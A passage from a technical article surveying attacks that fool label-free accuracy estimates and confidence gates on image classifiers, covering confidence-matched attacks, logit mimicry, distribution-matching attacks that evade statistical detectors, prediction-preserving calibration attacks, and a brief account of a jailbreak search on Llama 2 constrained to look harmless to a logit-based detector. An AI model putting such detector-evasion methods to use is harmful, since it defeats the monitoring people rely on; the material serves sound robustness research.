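Garg and colleagues draw a corollary: without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate it with two overlapping normal distributions (bell curves), one for each class. In the clean data, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from the class 0 curve, and in the new data this share is $\beta$. There are two explanations for the change:

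- Under label shift, class 0 has become more or less common, and each class still looks the same.
- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs has changed, and each input keeps its old label probabilities.

Both explanations predict the same distribution of new inputs. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$. A classifier that always predicts "class 1" is wrong on 80% of the new inputs under label shift, but on about 66% under covariate shift.

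The paper's claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong and depends on a sign error in the proof. The rates are equal if $\alpha = 0.5$ and the classifier's boundary lies midway between the two centres. The corollary is unaffected, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent result with the same structure, for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. Within every class, the list should contain the true label at a set rate, say 90%. The classifier lists a class if its score for that class passes a threshold. The paper constructs two versions of the new data that contain the same inputs. In one, members of a certain class occur only where the classifier recognises them well. In the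 other, they also occur where it scores them poorly, so that class needs a looser threshold. It is impossible to tell which version is true from unlabelled inputs, however many there are. A rule that has to work for both must return longer lists than the first version requires.

Listing every class would always satisfy the coverage requirement, but the lists would be useless. Similarly, an accuracy estimate of "between 0 and 100%" is always correct but useless.

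Useful estimates are still possible when an assumption links the old data to the new. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one such case. In their toy model, each input has one feature that fully determines the class and another that is only correlated with it, and the classifier relies on both. If only the strength of that correlation changes, ATC's threshold stays correct, because accuracy and the share of low confidences change together. But the guarantee fails, and ATC overestimates accuracy, if the new data lack the most extreme values of the feature that determines the class. An attacker who matches the confidence distribution is deliberately breaking the link between confidence and accuracy that ATC depends on.

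### Does an unchanged labelling rule help?

An objection is that adversarial examples seem to satisfy just such an assumption, covariate shift, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Garg and colleagues show that covariate shift can make accuracy identifiable. The error rate on the new data is then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction for } x \text{ is wrong}]\right].$$

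Each labelled clean input is weighted by how much more or less common inputs like it have become. The clean data must therefore cover the regions that the new inputs come from, because where $p_{\text{clean}}(x)$ is 0 there are no labelled examples to reweight.

Ordinary adversarial examples often seem to fail this condition. Researchers describe realistic images as lying near a manifold, a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) examined how attacks move images relative to this manifold in EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels never vary. An attack that alters those pixels produces an image with zero probability under the clean data. Regular adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle, and their distance from it was about equal to the size of the perturbation.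 *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern for CLIP: its internal representations of attacked images extend further in directions that are rare among clean images.

Attacks can stay on the manifold too. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the data are artificial points on spheres, and the distance from the centre decides the class. The attack returns to the same sphere after each step of PGD, so every point it produces has the original class and lies where clean data can occur. Attacked photographs are harder to check because nobody has an exact description of realistic photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold and found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

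If attacked images did lie where clean images lie, accuracy would be identifiable in principle, but still not from confidences. In the 1,000-image example, 40 of the 800 most confident answers were wrong before the attack and 648 were wrong after it. The correct weights would average 16.2 for the clean images that the classifier got wrong at this confidence and 0.2 for those it got right. Together they average

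$$0.05 \times 16.2 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 1.$$

Garg and colleagues tested an estimator that computes its weights from confidence alone. If the clean and adversarial confidence distributions matched, all its weights would be 1 and it would return the clean accuracy of 90%. To find the weights of 16.2 and 0.2, engineers would have to compare the distributions of the images themselves. An estimator that did so would no longer satisfy the first premise, and comparing distributions over thousands of pixel values is much harder than comparing two histograms.

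An unchanged labelling rule also doesn't guarantee success in the related problem of training a classifier for new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases in which the rule is unchanged and the two input distributions are close by a standard measure, yet the learned classifier's error rate exceeds 50% with high probability.

### Does reading the other probabilities help?

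The version of ATC that uses negative entropy also falls outside the first premise, because entropy depends on the whole probability vector. With two classes, the top probability determines the entropy, so matching the first also matches the second. With three or more classes, vectors with the same top probability can have different entropies. For example, (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have entropies of 0.72 and 0.95. An attacker who matches only the top probability may therefore change the entropy-based estimate.

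An attacker can change the classifier's answer without changing its confidence by permuting the probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. If the attacked picture gets 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 instead, the answer changes to "dog", but the three numbers are the same. The top probability, the entropy and the confidence after temperature scaling, at any temperature, are therefore also the same. If the attacker permutes the logits, the energy score stays the same too.

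Even on non-adversarial data, entropy adds little to what confidence already shows. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, predicted a CIFAR-100 network's error rate on corrupted pictures from several such measures and compared the mistakes in the predictions from each. The mistakes from using entropy had a correlation of 0.98 with those from using average confidence and 0.93 with those from using ATC. They call the methods almost equivalent and say this is because they all manipulate the logits.

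A permutation can still leave traces in how often the classifier predicts each class. Zang and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and the true class proportions:

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \bigl|P(\text{predicted class} = k) - P(\text{true class} = k)\bigr|.$$

If ten classes are equally common and the attacker turns every answer into "cat", the right-hand side is 0.9. Anyone who knows the true proportions can conclude, without any labels, that at least 90% of the answers are wrong. POT uses this information, and its estimated error rate is never less than half this distance. But as in the radar example, mistakes that balance out between the classes leave the proportions unchanged, so the bound is 0 however high the error rate is.

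An attacker can defeat every estimator that uses only the probability vectors by exchanging whole vectors between images. For example, if a data set contains equal numbers of cats and dogs and the classifier is right on 90% of each, the attacker can pair every cat picture with a dog picture and make each produce the vector that the other produced before. The collection of vectors is unchanged, so average confidence, entropy, class proportions, POT and the nuclear norm all stay the same, but accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The premises of the original argument still hold if "probability vector" replaces "confidence" throughout. Exchanging logit vectors would extend this to estimators that use the logits, but it is harder for the attacker, who has to make each image produce a particular number for every class instead of a single confidence.

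## How an attacker builds inputs with matching confidence

Ordinary attacks change a classifier's confidences as well as its answers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this happens. PGD keeps perturbing the input after the prediction has changed, so the wrong class ends up with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop close to the decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal probabilities.

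Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the effect of PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The AUROC, here the chance that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random attacked one, was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had higher confidence in about 98 of 100 pairs. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018), confidence jumped to 100% almost as soon as the attack began to work.

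Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how strongly the classifier should favor the wrong class. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that confidence in the wrong answers is low when this setting is zero and almost 100% at some higher values. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) counts an attack on a two-class detector of manipulated images as successful only if the wrong class's logit exceeds the right one's by a chosen amount. For example, a gap of 2.94 corresponds to a confidence of 0.95.

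Attackers have long been able to raise a classifier's confidence or set a minimum for it. A confidence-matched attack needs more control, because it has to change predictions while keeping the whole confidence distribution the same as on clean data.

### An objective with two terms

For $n$ images $x_i$ with perturbations $\delta_i$, the attacker can combine both aims in one objective:

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{wrong}}(x_i+\delta_i)\;+\;\lambda\,D(P_{\text{attacked}},P_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \text{every } \delta_i \text{ within the budget.}$$

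The first term is small when the classifier gives a wrong class high probability. The second is the distance between the attacked and clean confidences. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary attack.

Researchers who test detectors of adversarial examples use the same form, with the detector's score in place of $D$. For instance, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) subtracts the classification loss and adds two weighted detector scores. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) reverses the roles of prediction and confidence by requiring every prediction to stay the same while the confidence changes.

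The attacker can define $D$ for each input or for the set as a whole. Matching each input means that every image keeps its own confidence. Matching the set means only that the histogram stays the same, so images may trade confidences, as in this example:

| Image | Clean confidence | Attacked confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

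The average change per image is 0.17, but the two histograms are identical. Average confidence, DoC and ATC can't tell the difference.

Matching the confidence distribution of the whole set gives the attacker more freedom than matching each input's confidence. If an image is hard to push to 0.95, it can take a lower value as long as another image reaches 0.95 instead. But the attacker has to plan the whole batch together, and if an engineer splits the batch by hospital or camera, the parts may no longer match. Matching each input avoids this problem for any split that doesn't depend on the predictions. It also works when inputs arrive one at a time.

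### Why a wrong answer at the clean confidence usually exists

If an ordinary attack on an image succeeds with high confidence, a confidence-matched version of it often has to exist, although an objective doesn't guarantee a solution in general.

The attacker starts with a correctly classified image with confidence $c$ above 1/2, and a version of it, produced by an attack within the budget, that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with confidence $c$ or higher. The attacker then gradually blends the clean image into the attacked one along a straight line.

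Every blend stays within the budget. If the full attack changes a pixel by 8 brightness levels, a 50% blend changes it by 4. At the start of the line the right class leads, and at the end the wrong class does, so at some point the wrong class must tie for the lead. Two equal probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so confidence at a tie is at most 1/2. After the last tie, the wrong class leads all the way to the end, while confidence goes from at most 1/2 to at least $c$. Confidence changes continuously along the line, so it must pass through $c$. At that point the prediction is wrong and the confidence is exactly what it was on the clean image. (If $c$ is exactly 1/2, the matching point may be the tie itself.)

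For example, suppose a two-class classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.80, and PGD perturbs the input until the classifier predicts "dog" with confidence 0.99. If the logits changed at a constant rate along the line from the original input to the perturbed one, the two classes would tie 23% of the way along, and the classifier would predict "dog" with confidence 0.80 at 46%. A confidence-matched attack can therefore need a smaller perturbation than the ordinary attack it starts from.

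The main premise is that the ordinary attack makes the classifier choose a wrong class with at least as much confidence as it had on the clean image. Kalita and Singh's results suggest that this is common for undefended networks. On four of their networks, plain PGD at 8/255 changed essentially every prediction, and confidence was nearly always higher on attacked images than on clean ones (AUROC 0.023). That AUROC compares random pairs of clean and attacked images rather than each image with its own attacked version, so some images may be exceptions.

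By the same reasoning, an attacker can remove errors as well as add them. If the attacker can alter a misclassified image so that the classifier assigns it to the correct class with enough confidence, some blend of the original and altered images will be classified correctly at the original confidence.

This argument requires only the top probability to match, so with more than two classes, the entropy and the temperature-scaled confidence may still change.

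#### Where the argument weakens

If the clean image's confidence is below 1/2, the line may contain no point with the same confidence. Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for fox, and that cat and dog tie at 0.45 each along the line. If the confidence in "dog" only rises from there, it never equals 0.40. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* describes attacks that raise the probabilities of several classes at once and so produce lower confidences. The attacker could try one of these, or leave low-confidence images alone and change others. Low confidences are likely to be more common when there are many classes.

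The match is approximate because image files store whole brightness levels. The 46% blend above would change some pixels by 3.7 levels instead of 8, and rounding 3.7 to 4 shifts the confidence a little. The attacker can compensate by adjusting other colour values, of which even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Small errors do little harm to the attack. If no confidence moves by more than 0.01, average confidence and DoC without regression move by at most one percentage point. ATC changes only if confidences within 0.01 of its threshold cross it.

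Networks trained to resist attack are a bigger obstacle, because the attacker may not reach any wrong class within the budget, let alone with high confidence. Grabinski, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that such networks are also much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean data. More of their images therefore probably have confidence below 1/2, where the argument fails. But lower clean confidences are also easier for the attacker to match, so the net effect isn't clear.

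Confidence also has to be continuous, or it could jump past $c$ without equalling it. This could happen with k-winners-take-all, a defence that uses a discontinuous function inside the network so that tiny changes to the input make the outputs jump. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, but they weren't trying to match confidence.

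### Setting accuracy without labels

The attacker doesn't need the true labels to lower accuracy by a chosen amount. Suppose clean accuracy is $A$, and the attacker picks a random fraction $r$ of the inputs and changes the prediction on each one at matched confidence. The untouched inputs contribute $(1-r)A$ to the new accuracy. Every attacked input that was right is now wrong. Some that were wrong may become right by luck, and if this happens to a share $s$ of them, then

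$$A' = (1-r)A + r(1-A)s.$$

When $A$ is high or there are many classes, the second term is small and accuracy is close to $(1-r)A$. With $A = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the first term is 18%. If there are ten classes and the attacker picks each new class at random, $s$ is about 1/9 and accuracy is 18.9%. With two classes, every error the attacker changes becomes a correct answer, and accuracy is 26%.

If the attacker randomly picks exactly 800 of 1,000 images, the resulting accuracy varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. Because the choice is random, accuracy falls by the same proportion at every confidence level, as in the 1,000-image example above.

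To reach a target accuracy $A^*$, the attacker sets $r = 1 - A^*/A$. This requires an estimate of $A$, and if the classifier is calibrated, the attacker can use its mean confidence on clean inputs. If some attempts fail, the attacker can replace the failures with clean images and try others.

It is harder to keep accuracy the same as on clean inputs while moving the errors to the most confident predictions, because the attacker must correct as many predictions as the attack spoils. This requires the true labels of some misclassified inputs, or a better classifier that can supply them.

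A small $r$ also makes the attack harder to detect by other means. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested batches of 50 images for signs of plain PGD in the network's hidden layers. The test flagged 100% of batches, after rounding, when at least 60% of the images were adversarial, 90% when 40% were, and 35% when 20% were. Attacking 20% of the inputs would still lower an accuracy of 90% to about 72%.

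### Logit mimicry and logit matching

No published experiment appears to have changed a classifier's predictions while measuring the distribution of top probabilities and keeping it fixed. The closest experiments match logits or hidden-layer statistics, and most were designed to fool detectors rather than accuracy estimates. *Aries* (2022), which proposes a way to estimate accuracy without labels, warns that an attacker could invalidate the estimate by pushing inputs towards or away from the decision boundary. It calls defending against such attacks an open problem.

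Two of the closest experiments attacked the same detector, from Roth and colleagues' 2019 paper *The Odds are Odd*. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. Noise tends to push ordinary adversarial examples back towards their true class, while clean images are more stable.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) responded with the logit mimicry attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. For every class, they averaged the logits of clean images that the network assigned to it, both without and with noise. They then perturbed each image so that its logits approached both averages for a wrong class. On a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a budget of 8/255, more than 99% of the attacks changed the prediction as intended. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Roth and colleagues' test caught at most 2.2% of them, and a neural network trained to spot unusual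 logits caught at most 1.6%.

Training a detector on the mimicry examples raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but a new attack aimed at that detector reduced it to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples.

However, their attack wouldn't necessarily preserve the confidence distribution, because it pulls all images in a class towards one average. Suppose half of the clean predictions in a two-class problem have confidence 0.99 and half have 0.55, for a mean of 0.77. The average logits correspond to a confidence of 0.92, so a perfect mimicry attack would replace both groups with a single spike at 0.92. The histogram would look abnormal even though each image looked normal on its own, and average confidence would overstate even the clean accuracy.

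Tramèr and colleagues' version is simpler. They picked one clean image from each class and perturbed other images until their logits were close to those of the chosen image from a wrong class:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z(x')$ are the logits of the attacked image and $z(x_t)$ those of the clean image from class $t$. This single term covers both of the attacker's aims, since copying the logits of a clean "dog" image gives the answer "dog" at an ordinary confidence. The attack always fooled the classifier at 8/255. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits under noise, it caught none, fewer than its false alarms on clean images.

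Matching attacked images to one clean image per class doesn't reproduce the clean spread of confidences either, because with ten classes, perfect matching would leave at most ten different values. An attacker could instead choose a different clean image for each attacked one, which would approximate the exchange of logit vectors described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail against networks trained to resist attack, citing earlier evidence that it's hard to give an image the logits of another class in such networks.

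### The statistical indistinguishability attack

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, applied the two-term objective to whole sets of images. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) minimises

$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MMD}_i(X_g,\,X_0+\Delta)\;+\;\sum_{j}L\bigl(\hat y(x_j+\Delta_j),\,T_j\bigr).$$

The first sum compares the attacked set $X_0+\Delta$ with a guide set $X_g$ of clean images at every layer of the network, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets that depends on how similar their members are within and across the sets. The second sum pushes each image $x_j$ towards a chosen wrong class $T_j$. The guide images have the same predicted classes as the attack's targets, so the attack also controls the mix of predictions.

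The detectors in the experiments tested whether a set of inputs came from the same distribution as clean data. They gave false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean sets. The table shows the results at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The layer test compares the sets separately at each layer, and its detection rate in the table is from the layer where that rate was highest. SAMMD, the strongest earlier test of this kind, uses the last hidden layer.

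| Data and network | Attack success | Layer test, 100 / 300 inputs | SAMMD, 100 / 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 3% / 7% | 0% / 6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 3% / 4% | 0% / 28% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 7% / 9% | 0% / 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 6% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 7% / 6% | 0% / 2% |

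By contrast, SAMMD detected every set of PGD examples with access to only 30 of them.

Raising the weight $\gamma$ made attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 harder for SAMMD to detect but less successful. At a low weight, every attack succeeded and SAMMD flagged 20% of sets of 300. At the weight used in the table, 97% of attacks succeeded and SAMMD flagged 6% of sets. At a high weight, 58% succeeded and SAMMD flagged 0.3%.

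Matching one layer didn't hide the attack at others. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer, the test there flagged 3% of sets, but the test at the fourteenth flagged all of them. They also paired each attacked image with its own random clean image and copied the clean image's values at a single layer. When they did this at the last hidden layer, the classifier misclassified every attacked image, and the test at that layer flagged no sets of 100, although tests at other layers did. This was their closest attack to the exchange of logit vectors, because the network computes its logits from the last hidden layer.

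#### What this implies for confidence

Kaya and colleagues don't report the distribution of top probabilities. If the attacked and clean sets had exactly the same distribution at the last hidden layer, their confidences would match too. But a test that finds no difference in 100 inputs doesn't prove there is none. With 2,000 attacked images, half of them used for tuning, SAMMD flagged 78% of the sets. The best layer test flagged 27% using 1,000 images.

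MMD may also miss some differences that a confidence histogram would show. Zhou and colleagues found that batches of ordinary adversarial examples had clearly more spread-out features than clean batches, yet the MMD values of the two largely overlapped. An attacker can take some reassurance from a different kind of test by Kaya and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell attacked from clean inputs by their hidden-layer values. It detected at most 6% of sets of 300.

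One of their experiments did involve a score based on the logits, called the energy score. They perturbed photographs of house numbers, which a CIFAR-10 network should treat as unfamiliar, to resemble CIFAR-10 images inside the network. Before the attack, a detector using the energy score misclassified 19% of one set when tuned to classify 95% of the other correctly. After the attack, it misclassified 95%, which is no better than chance. The attack therefore made the two sets' energy scores hard to tell apart, with a perturbation budget of only 0.01.

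SIA can also hide errors that the attacker didn't cause. Artificial snow on Tiny-ImageNet pictures, which is known to make classifiers less accurate, was easy to detect from 100 inputs. After Kaya and colleagues perturbed the snowy pictures, the test flagged no sets, even with 300 inputs in each.

#### Unseen and robust models

SIA was weaker against networks other than the one used to build the attack. Between two separately trained ResNet-50 networks, 46% of the attacks succeeded, and the best layer test flagged 84% of sets of 100, compared with 3% in the white-box case. Between different architectures, success ranged from 24% to 46% and detection from 89% to 99%. PGD examples with similar success rates were even easier to detect, at 99% to 100% from 50 inputs. Confidence matching should also transfer poorly, because an image with confidence 0.80 on the substitute model may have a quite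 different confidence on the target.

Training a network to resist attack made this attack less effective and easier to detect, but didn't stop it. Against a network trained this way by Mądry and colleagues, the attack succeeded 42% of the time at the usual budget. SAMMD flagged 37% of the attack's sets of 300 examples, whereas it flagged every set of PGD examples with the same success rate. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased the attack's success rate to 82%, but the detection rate only to 46%.

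### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have used similar objectives against newer detectors, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues adapted PGD to lower their own test statistic while raising the classification loss. They credit the idea partly to Kaya and colleagues. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the test flagged 82% of batches of 10 such images and 99.8% of batches of 20. A joint attack in *Learning to Verify* (2026) got past the proposed detector 99.8% of the time before the detector was trained on such attacks, and 53.8% of the time afterwards.

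Some attacks stay hidden only by losing most of their success. Kalita and Singh added a penalty for predictions that change under mild image edits such as blur and rotation. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, a small penalty lowered the success rate from 100% to 86%, and a large one lowered it to 9%. Their attack used one objective and 20 steps, and they say that stronger attacks might avoid this trade-off. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) also reports a very low success rate for attacks that imitate how a series of models responds to clean images. These attacks had to match more than a single confidence value, so the results don't show that matching confidence alone would reduce success as much.

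Researchers have looked most directly at output probabilities in malware detection. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, require an attack to make malware look harmless to a classifier and also to keep a drift detector from sending it to a human analyst. They report that some attacks that work on the classifier work poorly on the drift detector.

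In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured the distribution of a classifier's output probabilities before and after an attack. They tried to limit the shift by penalising changes to the input features. With this penalty and a very small budget, the outputs barely moved, but the classifier labelled only about 3% of the malware as harmless, and it may have missed some of that even without the attack. Without a penalty and at a much larger budget, it labelled 72% as harmless. The population stability index, which compares the shares of outputs in each bin, was then 0.511, up from 0.103 at a twentieth of that budget.

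Acharya and Zhang tracked the probability of the malware class on malware samples. When the classifier changes its answer from "malware" at 0.95 to "harmless" at 0.95, that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, while the top probability stays the same. If the share of malware samples with a malware probability below 1/2 rises from 3% to 72%, the distribution of that probability must change, but the distribution of the top probability can stay the same. Their result is therefore evidence of a conflict between attack success and stable outputs only when the output measured is the malware probability.

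This monitoring was possible because Acharya and Zhang knew that every sample was malware. An engineer with unlabelled data could still compare how often the classifier labels a sample as malware, but that share can stay the same if mistakes in both directions cancel out, as in the radar example.

Inputs with matching confidence are harder to build in text. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an attack that searches for a prompt to make the Llama 2 language model answer a harmful request. When the attack also had to keep the output logits close to those for harmless prompts, the logits stayed within the normal range for harmless prompts, but the attack never succeeded in 500 steps. The paper suggests that the two aims conflict. The straight-line argument doesn't apply here, because there is no text halfway between two prompts.

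## Attacks that keep every answer and move only the confidence

A prediction-preserving attack changes only a classifier's confidence in its answers, without changing any of the answers. Accuracy therefore can't change, but the confidence scores may no longer show which answers are reliable.

| | Confidence-matched attack | Prediction-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The confidence distribution | Every predicted answer, and therefore accuracy |
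| Changed | Predictions, and usually accuracy | The confidence of individual answers |
| Who is misled | Anyone who estimates accuracy from confidence or relies on a confidence gate | Anyone who relies on a gate or on the order of the confidences |
| What could give it away | Measuring accuracy with labels | A change in the confidence distribution, if the attacker allows one |

Lowering confidence is easier than changing an answer. On the straight line from a clean picture to an attacked one, confidence has to fall to 1/2 or below before the answer changes, so an attacker can stop earlier, at any confidence between the clean value and 1/2. An attacker can't always raise confidence, because the budget may not allow a picture that the classifier labels with higher confidence.

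### Exchanging confidences among 1,000 images

An attack can belong to both columns of the table. For example, the earlier classifier has 800 images at a confidence of 0.95, 100 at 0.85 and 100 at 0.55. Of its 100 errors, 40 are at 0.95 and 60 are at the two lower levels. The attacker pairs each of those 60 errors with a correct answer at 0.95 and swaps their confidences.

All 100 errors now have a confidence of 0.95. The counts are the same as in the earlier variant, where the attacker changed 120 answers and kept the confidences the same, so accuracy is again 90%, the AUROC 0.39 and the ECE 0.12. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 still accepts 800 answers, but only 87.5% of them are right, down from 95%. The gate is therefore less accurate than accepting every answer.

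Someone who knew only the classifier's confidence on each image and whether its answer was right couldn't tell this attack from the earlier one.

The label-free estimates of 90% are again correct, and the predicted class proportions can't change because the predictions stay the same. If the attacker swaps whole probability vectors only between images with the same predicted class, entropy, POT, the nuclear norm and the class-by-class averages also stay the same.

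An attacker must know which answers are wrong to move every error to the top confidence level. Without labels, the attacker can shuffle the confidences at random among all the images. A more harmful attack treats low confidence as a sign of error. The attacker raises the 200 less confident images to 0.95 and lowers 200 random images from the top level to take their places. The table shows the average result for these two attacks.

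| Attack | Right at 0.95 (of 800) | Right at 0.85 (of 100) | Right at 0.55 (of 100) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy of answers accepted at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 85 | 55 | 0.74 | 0 | 95% |
| Shuffled, no labels | 720 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 90% |
| Low raised, high lowered, no labels | 710 | 95 | 95 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 88.75% |
| Errors raised, using labels | 700 | 100 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 87.5% |

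So even an attacker without labels could make the gate worse than useless without changing accuracy or the confidence histogram. This conclusion comes from a calculation. The experiments below don't test it, because they kept the answers fixed but let the confidence distribution change.

### Making errors the most confident answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). They kept the predictions fixed because a company that monitors its model's accuracy would notice an attack that lowered it.

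ACE uses the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class to take one step that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the prediction, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the prediction, it returns the clean image. In the black-box version, the gradient comes from a group of substitute networks, and the attacker needs only the target's predicted labels.

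They measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of answers. Ranking the answers randomly would give roughly the overall error rate, so a value above that means that choosing answers by confidence is worse than choosing them at random. The table shows the results on ImageNet for the black-box version, with budgets on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

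| Network | Overall error rate | Average error rate, clean | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

At the larger budget, ranking answers by confidence was worse than ordering them at random for all five networks. This was true of ResNet50 even at a budget of 0.005, probably because the substitutes were ten other ResNet50 networks. With full access to EfficientNetB0 and a budget of 0.005, the attack shifted confidence so that almost all of the network's 20% most confident answers were wrong.

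Galil and El-Yaniv also report that a budget of 0.0005 doubled ResNet50's average error rate to 14.2%. That budget is about an eighth of one brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, so an attacker would have to feed the altered numbers directly to the network. A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one level, so it doesn't have this problem.

More elaborate confidence measures were somewhat harder to attack but still failed. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks that averages their probabilities, the average error rate rose from 6.4% to 29.1% when the substitutes had other architectures and to 38.1% when they were also ResNet50s. SelectiveNet is trained with a built-in gate that accepts or rejects each answer. With full access and a budget of 0.005, the attack raised the error rate among one version's accepted answers from 0.67% to 8.29%. The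 network's error rate over all answers was 6.46%, so using this gate also became worse than accepting every answer.

ACE needs the true label of every input it attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a more accurate model could supply the labels, or that the attacker might not care about correctness. Someone who wanted to ruin a lender, for example, could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one.

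The attack changes the confidence distribution. In histograms for EfficientNetB0, confidence falls on right answers and rises on wrong ones. About 78% of the answers were right, so mean confidence probably fell, and DoC would then have estimated a drop in accuracy that hadn't happened.

### Moving all confidences up, down or at random

*Calibration Attacks* tests four kinds of prediction-preserving attack. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the top class and the runner-up. The overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does, and is the only one of the four that requires knowing which answers are right. The random confidence attack moves the confidence towards a target chosen at random for each image.

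The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 88.1% throughout. The attacker could query the network but not see inside it.

| Attack | Needs labels | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | No | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | No | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Yes | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | No | 0.514 | 0.558 |

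The attacks needed few queries. Half of the images took no more than about 43, and the overconfidence attack typically took only one.

All four attacks visibly shift the confidence distribution. After three of them, an accuracy estimate based on average confidence would be around 50%, some 40 points too low. This false alarm might lead an engineer to withdraw a classifier whose accuracy hadn't changed. The overconfidence attack is less conspicuous. It raises mean confidence by 0.08, and DoC would estimate an accuracy of 96%.

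In theory, maximum miscalibration could do more damage. If accuracy is $A$ and there are $K$ classes, the lowest possible confidence in a right answer is $1/K$, and the highest possible confidence in a wrong one is 1. The ECE would then be

$$A\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-A)\cdot 1 = 1-\frac{A}{K},$$

or 0.99 for this network. *Calibration Attacks* attributes the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. The objective may also contribute. It brings the top two classes level, which can leave each with a probability near 1/2, whereas a confidence of $1/K$ requires all 100 classes to be level.

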